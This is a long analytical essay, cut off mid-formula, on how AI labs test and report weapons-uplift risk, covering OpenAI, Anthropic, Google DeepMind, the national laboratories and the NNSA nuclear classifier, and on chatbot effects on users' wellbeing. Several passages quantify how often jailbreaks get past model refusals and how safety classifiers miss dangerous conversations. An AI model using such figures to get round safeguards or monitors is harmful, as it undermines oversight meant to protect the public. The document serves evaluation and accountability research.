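OpenAI's study had a proper comparison group and blind marking by people who knew the subject, but it had statistical weaknesses. OpenAI said that cost, time and security had limited the number of participants. The security concern was that each extra participant would learn about biological threats. OpenAI also admitted that it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

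### How a statistical correction can hide an effect

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Anyone who runs many tests at that level will get false alarms. OpenAI compared its groups on five measures for each of five tasks, among both biologists and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been

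1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

OpenAI guarded against false positives from multiple comparisons with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a result counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time.

The correction makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose a model raises scores by 0.7 standard deviations, enough to lift an average participant above about three quarters of the people without it. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected one-sided test would detect this effect about four times in five, but the corrected test only about one time in four. The rest of the time, the researchers would report no significant effect even though the model helps substantially.

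OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that it should have done this. He wrote that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who search through many comparisons without a hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He thought the mistake was probably innocent, but said that as a journal reviewer he would have sent the paper back for revision.

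Marcus also looked at how many people scored at least eight out of ten, the level OpenAI had treated as a sign of concern. On each of the five tasks, more biologists reached that level with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. The comparison overstates the evidence because the same biologists did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger people, it would tend to do better on every task. On one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the level, compared with one of the 25 without it. These numbers are too small to establish or rule out a fourfold uplift.

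OpenAI's researchers warned that common statistical methods are better at preventing false alarms than missed dangers. They also interpreted their results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats, so OpenAI did not claim to have shown that the effect was zero. But "at most" states an upper bound, which a failed significance test doesn't provide. The Bloomberg report that Marcus quotes restated the finding as GPT-4 posing at most a slight risk of helping people create biological threats.

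### Strong scores and reassuring conclusions

OpenAI's next models did better than its earlier ones. In the autumn of 2024, the company reported that o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan an attack but could not meaningfully help novices. The blog Planned Obsolescence objected that the test results did not clearly establish the claim about novices.

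By spring 2025, models were beating specialists on written tests. The best known of these is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even on questions in their own specialities (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

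In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the labs' reports mostly did not support their claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. The labs published strong results but usually did not explain why those results indicated safety.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It tested o3, its newest model, on four biology tests. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was close to its ceiling, and it equalled or beat human experts on the other three. A reader could reasonably conclude that o3 could already give novices meaningful help, and OpenAI did not explain why it concluded otherwise.

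Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottlenecks in weapons work. It published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, but no human scores to compare them with. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, later added the experts' scores. Gemini did better than the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had faced a harder format, so the comparison flatters Gemini there.)

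Anthropic released two models together in May 2025 and applied stricter safeguards only to the stronger one, Claude Opus 4. It said the other, Claude Sonnet 4, remained below its thresholds of concern. Its system card contained unusually extensive evidence. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of labs by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic with more than ten biological and chemical evaluations, including an uplift trial and an attempt by specialists at the consultancy Deloitte to draw out dangerous answers. But Anthropic mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

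Stein-Perlman also suspected that the labs were underestimating their models by testing them badly. Reed and colleagues show how a test's format can have this effect. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test that asked for a single correct answer, which suggested that o3 was no better. When SecureBio later asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation to use the harder format when OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI did not ignore it.

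Reed and colleagues accept that a lab may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together instead of binding itself to a fixed score, and that a full account of how it tested a model could help attackers or competitors. Another defence is that written tests are weak evidence of whether a model is useful in practice, so even a very high score does not necessarily mean that the model is dangerous. Later laboratory evidence partly supports this. But a lab that discounts high scores needs other evidence that its model is safe, and the reports of spring 2025 offered little.

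### What the reports left out

Outsiders could not settle these disputes, partly because the reports omitted so much. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers give to a model. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and the labs. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

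| Group | What a lab's report should contain |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The capability tested, the results that would rule danger in or out, a sample question |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, the origin of the marking scheme, how well markers agreed |
| Getting the best from the model | The exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time, the prompts and tools used |
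| Model's results | Typical scores, their uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Human scores and how the lab recruited the people, or a reason for having none |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, any notable disagreements, the time allowed for interpretation before release |

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write the standard, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before finalising their judgements, they sent drafts to the companies and considered any objections. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19.

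All three reports failed seven of the criteria completely. None included a sample question, a full description of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

The labs wrote these reports before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available. The scores measure only how well a lab describes its tests, so a lab could earn full marks by carefully describing a useless test. The missing statement about contrary evidence is a more serious fault, because without it a reader can't tell whether any result would have led the lab to call its model dangerous. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI set indicative thresholds in advance for its own use. Its staff therefore did some of what scientific practice requires, but readers could not check it.

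Reed and colleagues also list who made each benchmark. Organisations outside the lab that used it wholly or partly developed every benchmark in the three reports. They included SecureBio, Gryphon Scientific, Deloitte and FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year on virology tasks it had developed with SecureBio. The labs' own specialists probably contributed most by choosing and adapting tests and interpreting the scores, but the reports explained the interpretation least well.

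### From "it can't" to "we can contain it"

Meanwhile the labs were changing what they claimed about weapons risk. Anthropic had run uplift trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 at AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of its safety policy. By the autumn of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, but they now said that safeguards kept the risk under control.

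This was more candid, and it also spared the labs from having to prove an upper bound on what their models can do. But a lab that admits its model might have a dangerous ability, and claims that safeguards keep the danger under control, needs upper bounds on other things. The main ones are how often a determined user gets past the filters that block dangerous answers, and how likely someone is to steal the model and run it without them. A virologist can judge whether an answer that got past the filters would matter, but estimating the chance of theft takes a computer security expert.

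The labs supported the new claim unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic outlined their filters and published fairly good evidence that the filters withstood attacks. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its own. xAI reported that, even without filters, its model answered none of a set of harmful requests by default. The model answered 1% of them when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to overcome a model's refusals. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

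The labs' claims probably changed mainly because their models became stronger. Neither staffing nor pressure from critics explains well why Anthropic reached different conclusions about two models it assessed in the same month. OpenAI had also described its models as on the cusp of danger before Stein-Perlman criticised it for failing to justify that judgement. Specialists inside and outside the labs supplied the tests and trials that revealed the models' progress, and without them the labs might have gone on making the old claim in good faith. Decisions that outside critics changed are harder to find. Critics may have affected how much the labs disclosed, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

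### A trial at the laboratory bench

None of the written tests showed whether a novice with a chatbot could do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025.

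The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The team preregistered its main outcome, completion of three core tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

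The trial avoided the dispute over OpenAI's correction because it had one main comparison, chosen before anyone had seen the results. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

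The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had chosen its size expecting 18.8% of the internet group to finish. At the rate they observed, they would have needed about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

The results for individual tasks were more informative. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body), 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was larger, and significant, among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to use more of these data. The model estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a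 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It also estimated about an 86% chance that AI helps at all.

Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 AI "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. Their estimate for a typical task is well below the fivefold effect that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a threshold for concern, but its interval doesn't exclude a doubling. The team had not planned the analysis that produced this estimate, so it deserves less confidence than the same interval from a planned analysis.

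AI seems to have helped participants start tasks and get further, but it often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show steps that are hard to convey in writing. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

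No lab employee was among the trial's authors, but one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and they report the signs of uplift prominently. However, the Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that assessed the risks of publication and authorised it, and that could have withheld the results.

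The group of outside specialists is also small. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, helped write the STREAM standard and score the labs' reports against it. Two of the standard's other authors work at SecureBio, whose tests the labs use. Their work, even if it is excellent, doesn't amount to several independent checks.

### The same generation of models on written tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, got a very different result with models from roughly the same period. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also did better than experts who used the internet without AI.

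Only 57 people took part, and most of the written results came from ten participants who alternated between working with and without AI. But even the lower end of the interval for the effect is well above a doubling.

AI models working alone often did better than the novice participants using them. The participants were therefore not getting as much from the models as they could have, and people with more practice might gain more. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards, which the labs were then starting to rely on in their public claims.

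An AI lab could cite the first experiment to argue that AI gives novices modest help, or the second to argue that it helps them enormously. Both claims may be right, since the first experiment measured laboratory success and the second measured answers to difficult questions. Which result matters more depends on what stops people from making weapons. OpenAI concluded from its 2024 study that dangerous information was already easy to find online, and that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the obstacles. If so, the laboratory trial matters more for novices, though the written results may matter more for a trained biologist who has a laboratory but lacks some specialised knowledge.

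### Reassurance goes out of date

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial, and later models are considerably stronger. Evidence of harm from a weak model usually remains relevant to stronger models, which can probably do whatever it did, but a finding of little harm cannot be assumed to hold for them. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after the trial ended.

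In April 2026, SecureBio spent a week testing two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version scored 52% on the harder format of the Virology Capabilities Test, above every human expert who had taken it. Three biologists with doctorates also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. SecureBio was unsure whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user, because it had not tested this systematically. These findings are good evidence that GPT-5.5 belongs in a high category of biological capability, but they don't establish whether the safeguards make the model safe to release.

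Once a model outperforms all the experts, such tests can reveal little about further progress. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai said that many biology tests were close to their ceiling and that it was still very uncertain what models could actually do.

Anthropic has responded by running uplift trials with better-qualified people. According to its system cards, biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-related written task with Claude Opus 4.5 (released in 2025) as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, average scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference. These trials are a clear advance on OpenAI's 2024 study, and a lab with such results can hardly claim that its model doesn't help experts.

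Anthropic now bases its reassurance on the finding that even the best plans from these trials would not have fully worked. But if 30 participants each produce a plan and none would work, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in ten, by the rule of three.

### How well did specialists predict the results?

Labs have to rely more on their specialists' judgement when experiments are slow and models score near the maximum on existing tests. Hong and colleagues' trial provides a rare check on such judgement, because subject experts and superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events, had forecast its outcome in a companion study. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In the trial, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group.

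Specialists forecast a success rate for the AI group that was about five times the actual rate. They erred on the side of caution, but the error shows how poorly even specialists could predict what a novice with a chatbot would achieve. With only nine successes in the whole trial, they can't fairly be blamed for missing the exact ratio, but they expected far more people to succeed.

Experts also misjudged which steps would be hard. Biologists traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells by eye. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle with it, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Other tasks were much harder than a pilot study and the consulted experts had suggested.

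Google DeepMind's claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on this kind of judgement, because the lab assumed it knew which stages of weapons work were the bottlenecks. Biologists are the right people to make that judgement, but they can be wrong about novices, whom they seldom watch working alone. A lab could test its specialists' judgement by asking them to predict how many novices will succeed at each stage, then publishing the predictions beside the results.

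## What do partnerships with national laboratories add?

A company can hire a virologist, but hiring a nuclear weapons expert would not let it use the details of how those weapons work. US law restricts much of that knowledge to people with a security clearance and an official need for it, and a cleared employee could not use it to write test questions at the company. Many of the people who work with it are at three national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. These belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

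The laboratories hold data that no company can train on. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, Sandia researcher Siva Rajamanickam blames the lack of such data for commercial models' poor answers to the NNSA's questions. A model can't have memorised documents it never saw, which is mildly reassuring. But it might still infer a classified fact from public ones, and only someone who already knew that fact could tell that it had.

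The laboratories also have secure testing rooms, working biology facilities, and staff whom the AI company does not employ. OpenAI wanted the biology facilities, and Anthropic needed the nuclear knowledge.

### OpenAI and Los Alamos

In July 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that it would study with Los Alamos how much GPT-4o could help people do laboratory work. Experts and novices would attempt harmless tasks, such as inserting foreign genes into an organism, that stand in for dangerous ones. They would be able to talk to GPT-4o and show it their equipment through a camera. OpenAI's own study of biological threats had tested only written answers, and the company acknowledged that describing a laboratory technique is much easier than carrying it out.

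According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), the work would follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding how dangerous a model is. The laboratory would therefore help measure the uplift, but OpenAI's policy would determine what level was unacceptable.

By December 2026, the only public result of this plan appeared to be a December 2025 pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. All ten used the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1 model.

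| | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Four of the ten people finished on the first attempt. If o1 had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least three of those four in the same group about half the time. The study therefore neither establishes uplift nor puts a useful limit on it. The researchers called the results consistent with uplift and asked for more participants. They had also helped people in both groups who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. Hong and colleagues' trial was about 15 times as large.

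The pilot also covered less than the two parties had announced. It included no experts, and the researchers gave up on the camera and voice version of ChatGPT after volunteers found it distracting. That version also kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none, a problem an engineer reading transcripts could easily have missed. Because of such mistakes, the researchers suggested that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

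The study of o1 appeared after OpenAI had released GPT-5. Because such trials are too slow to repeat for every model, the researchers propose running one or a few large ones, perhaps through a consortium, to find exactly where AI helps novices. Testers could then build a benchmark from those moments and run it on each new model.

Los Alamos was clearly competent to do this work and fairly independent of OpenAI. The laboratory paid for the study from its own research funds, and an ethics board approved it. OpenAI provided access to the models, and two of its employees gave technical help, all of which the researchers disclosed. Neither party announced who could approve or block publication, but the study came out. Its weakness was its small size, which independence does not fix. Three days after the date on the study, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy*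 (2025) praised the careful design of the bioscience work but gave no results.

### A nuclear claim made without the government

In February 2025 OpenAI assessed deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, and concluded that it "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear or radiological weapons. The evidence came from 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and a second set of questions that tested harder expert knowledge that was sensitive but unclassified.

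OpenAI added that it had used no classified information, that this limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy. This was candid, but the limitation makes OpenAI's conclusion hard to interpret. If a weapons programme is most likely to get stuck at the steps OpenAI couldn't test, performance on the other steps would be weak evidence about the risk.

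OpenAI also argued that the material for a bomb and the plants that make it are tightly controlled, expensive and difficult to conceal. An outsider can check this without a security clearance, and it probably supports the claim better than the test scores do. This argument is less persuasive for radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and need no enriched uranium.

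Some of OpenAI's researchers have security clearances. When the company supplied its models to the nuclear laboratories in January 2025, it promised that cleared staff would review how the laboratories used them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. They could understand a classified finding about a model but couldn't explain it to the public.

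### Anthropic and the NNSA

Anthropic had turned to the government earlier. From April 2024, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic later described this as a year of red teaming, and they continued to evaluate its models together afterwards. Anthropic published no findings at the time, although Firstpost reported that it meant to share its results with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

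In August 2025 the partners shared more of their work with the public. They had built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, to separate worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The work took four steps.

1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs, based on its red teaming, at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
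2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate several hundred artificial ones, some dangerous and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and they repeated the cycle.

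Artificial prompts let Anthropic and the NNSA work together even though Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations and the NNSA couldn't share its secrets.

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures reveal roughly what the test contained. With no false alarms, every error was a missed dangerous prompt. If h is the share of prompts that were dangerous, then

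0.052 × h = 0.038,

which makes h about 73%. In a test of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter in use, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear matters is harmless. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged conversations would be dangerous. Anthropic found false alarms in real traffic, for example when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless.

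The reported detection rate may also be too high. Anthropic called the testing preliminary and did not state whether the final figures came from fresh prompts or from ones it had used to improve the classifier. It gave no detection rate for real conversations, where it cannot know how many dangerous ones the classifier missed. Its best evidence from real use was that the classifier caught some Anthropic testers who were asking dangerous questions and didn't know it was running. When announced, the classifier was monitoring an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. If that was 10%, it would catch at most about one in ten dangerous conversations, however accurate it was.

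The NNSA was about as competent a partner as Anthropic could have found, but its independence is harder to judge. During the red teaming, it examined another organisation's product. It then supplied the warning signs for the classifier and checked the labels, so by the end it was partly examining its own work. Anthropic produced the percentages, and nobody outside the partnership appears to have repeated the test.

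The percentages also don't measure how much Claude could help someone build a weapon if no safeguard stopped it, which is what the red teaming examined. As with biological weapons, the public claim is now about containing the danger, and the evidence about the danger itself is secret.

### What secrecy costs

There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. If the NNSA announced that Claude had correctly solved a particular design problem, the announcement would confirm the solution to anyone who had the transcript. Even a list of Claude's mistakes could help a weapons designer rule out wrong approaches. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* likewise releases material only after expert review.

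People outside therefore have to trust whoever knows the answers. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists welcomes cooperation between labs and the government and doubts that current models are very worrying in most cases. But he warns that secrecy requires a lot of trust in the people who decide what such a classifier should look for, according to Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute worries instead that largely unregulated companies will gain access to national-security information, so she has more reason to object if a government tells a lab more in order to improve its safeguards.

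The partners could publish some facts about an evaluation without helping a bomb-maker, such as which models the NNSA tested, how many specialists took part, what result would have alarmed them and whether any of them disagreed with the conclusion. A second team with security clearances that had no part in building the classifier could repeat the tests and publish only whether it agreed. Anthropic disclosed roughly how long the red teaming lasted and where it took place, but not what the NNSA concluded.

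Findings that officials don't publish can still reach the public in a distorted form. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, an unnamed official then told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment, and the public cannot tell whether the model broke into the systems within hours or only found vulnerabilities in that time.

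The federal government has also kept its rules for testing new models secret. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, as of September 2026 neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part. Publishing the general standards for a test seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

### Partners, customers and examiners

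The laboratories that examine AI models also use them. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide its models to about 15,000 scientists associated with the national laboratories, partly through Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos describes hundreds of applications, from designing materials to developing quantum algorithms. By February 2026 Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

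The laboratories and companies also work together on the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to speed up science with AI. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects in the $5 billion programme. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the department in December 2025 to support such work. When it announced the memorandum, the company listed the Los Alamos biology study alongside the Venado deployment and an event where more than 1,000 scientists tried AI models. These activities involve different commitments, and not all of them are safety checks.

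| Arrangement | Example | What it can show about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: the laboratory examines the company's model | The NNSA's red teaming of Claude | How dangerous the model is, if someone publishes the conclusion |
| Joint research: both parties contribute to a study or tool | The biology pilot; the nuclear classifier | Whatever the study measured, with both parties having a stake in the project |
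| Purchase or supply: the laboratory uses the model | OpenAI's models on Venado; Claude at Livermore | That the laboratory finds the model useful and acceptable for its own staff |
| Memorandum of understanding: the parties plan to cooperate | OpenAI and the Genesis Mission | Nothing until a specific project produces results |

A national laboratory's decision to run a model on a classified network is poor evidence that the model is safe for the public. Staff there have clearances and work under supervision, so their use of the model shows little about what a malicious stranger might do with it.

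A laboratory that is a company's customer can still examine its models fairly. It has good reason to look for faults in a system it relies on, and it loses nothing if the company's share price falls. But a manager who has built a research programme around a company's models might hesitate to say that the next one is too dangerous to release, especially if the laboratory is waiting for it. The Los Alamos group set up to study AI risk was also meant to "help promote the secure deployment of AI tools". No public evidence shows that such interests have altered a finding. A laboratory could reduce suspicion of bias by keeping its evaluators separate from the people who negotiate access to models.

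Partnerships with national laboratories are also vulnerable to unrelated disputes between an AI lab and the government. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The order put at risk the partnership best placed to find out whether Claude could help a terrorist build a bomb, although the dispute did not concern that question. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The outcome of that review does not appear to be public.

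## Have social scientists and clinicians changed what labs say about harm to users?

Researchers can study how chatbots affect users without a security clearance, but much of the evidence is in private conversations that only the labs hold. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied whether people were becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined an analysis of users' private conversations with a randomised trial.

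### Emotional dependence on ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. Nobody read the conversations, which protected users' privacy but made odd results hard to investigate. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk with ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage attachment. They followed about 6,000 of its heaviest users for three months. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half their conversations.

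The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a survey, in which only a minority of users regarded ChatGPT as a friend. Users chose whether to answer. The survey appeared only on the website, although Advanced Voice Mode had started on phones, so the people most attached to the voice may never have seen the survey.

The team recruited 2,539 people for the trial and paid $100 to each of the 981 who finished. It asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person an engaging voice, a neutral voice or text only, and asked them to discuss personal topics, practical topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or unhealthy use of it. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with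 the chatbot, according to the trial's full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The team registered its questions in advance, and an outside ethics board approved the trial.

By the end of the study, participants were on average less lonely, but they also socialised less. Those who spent the most time with ChatGPT were lonelier than the others and reported growing dependence and more unhealthy use. Among people who used ChatGPT for equal lengths of time, those using either voice did better on most measures than those using text, but long use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising.

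Phang and colleagues regret that they had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness might have fallen anyway, so the trial can compare versions of ChatGPT but not show whether ChatGPT itself is good or bad for people. The researchers also did not randomise how long people used it, and participants who began with less social contact tended to use it more. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation (0.22²), whichever caused the other.

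Comparing people with equal usage can also hide harm. Suppose an engaging voice leads someone to talk for two hours a day instead of ten minutes, and the extra time replaces evenings with friends. An analysis that holds time constant leaves that loss out of the comparison between voices. This may have mattered here, because the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic.

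Comparing averages can also miss rare harms. With about 327 people each assigned to the engaging voice, the neutral voice and text, a simple comparison of two groups would detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations about 80% of the time. If the engaging voice made one person in 100 worse by two standard deviations, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, far too little to detect. Phang and colleagues recommend that future research concentrate on the heaviest users, which follows from their results, but they did not claim that ChatGPT was harmless to everyone else.

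### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of a crisis or of unusual attachment. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Daily Aus, so even a small percentage meant a large number of people.

| | Share of weekly users | Number, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
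|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the number showing at least one of these signs was between 1.2 million, if the groups overlapped completely, and 2.96 million, if they did not overlap.

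OpenAI called conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, replied that 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users "can be quite a few people", in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*. Both statements are true, but the percentage shows how likely a typical user is to be in trouble, while the total shows how much help the company's users need. The total can also rise while the percentage falls. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the rate would have had to fall from 0.15% to 0.13% to keep the number showing signs of suicidal planning at 1.2 million.

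A weekly rate also does not measure how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share stays at 0.15% if the same users show signs of suicidal planning every week, but rises to 7.8%, 52 times as high, if they are different people each week.

To get these rates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and used an automated system to find conversations that matched. It warned that to catch a useful share of the real cases, it had to accept some false alarms. If p is the true share of users in crisis, s the fraction of them the system catches and f the fraction of other users it flags by mistake, the share it flags is

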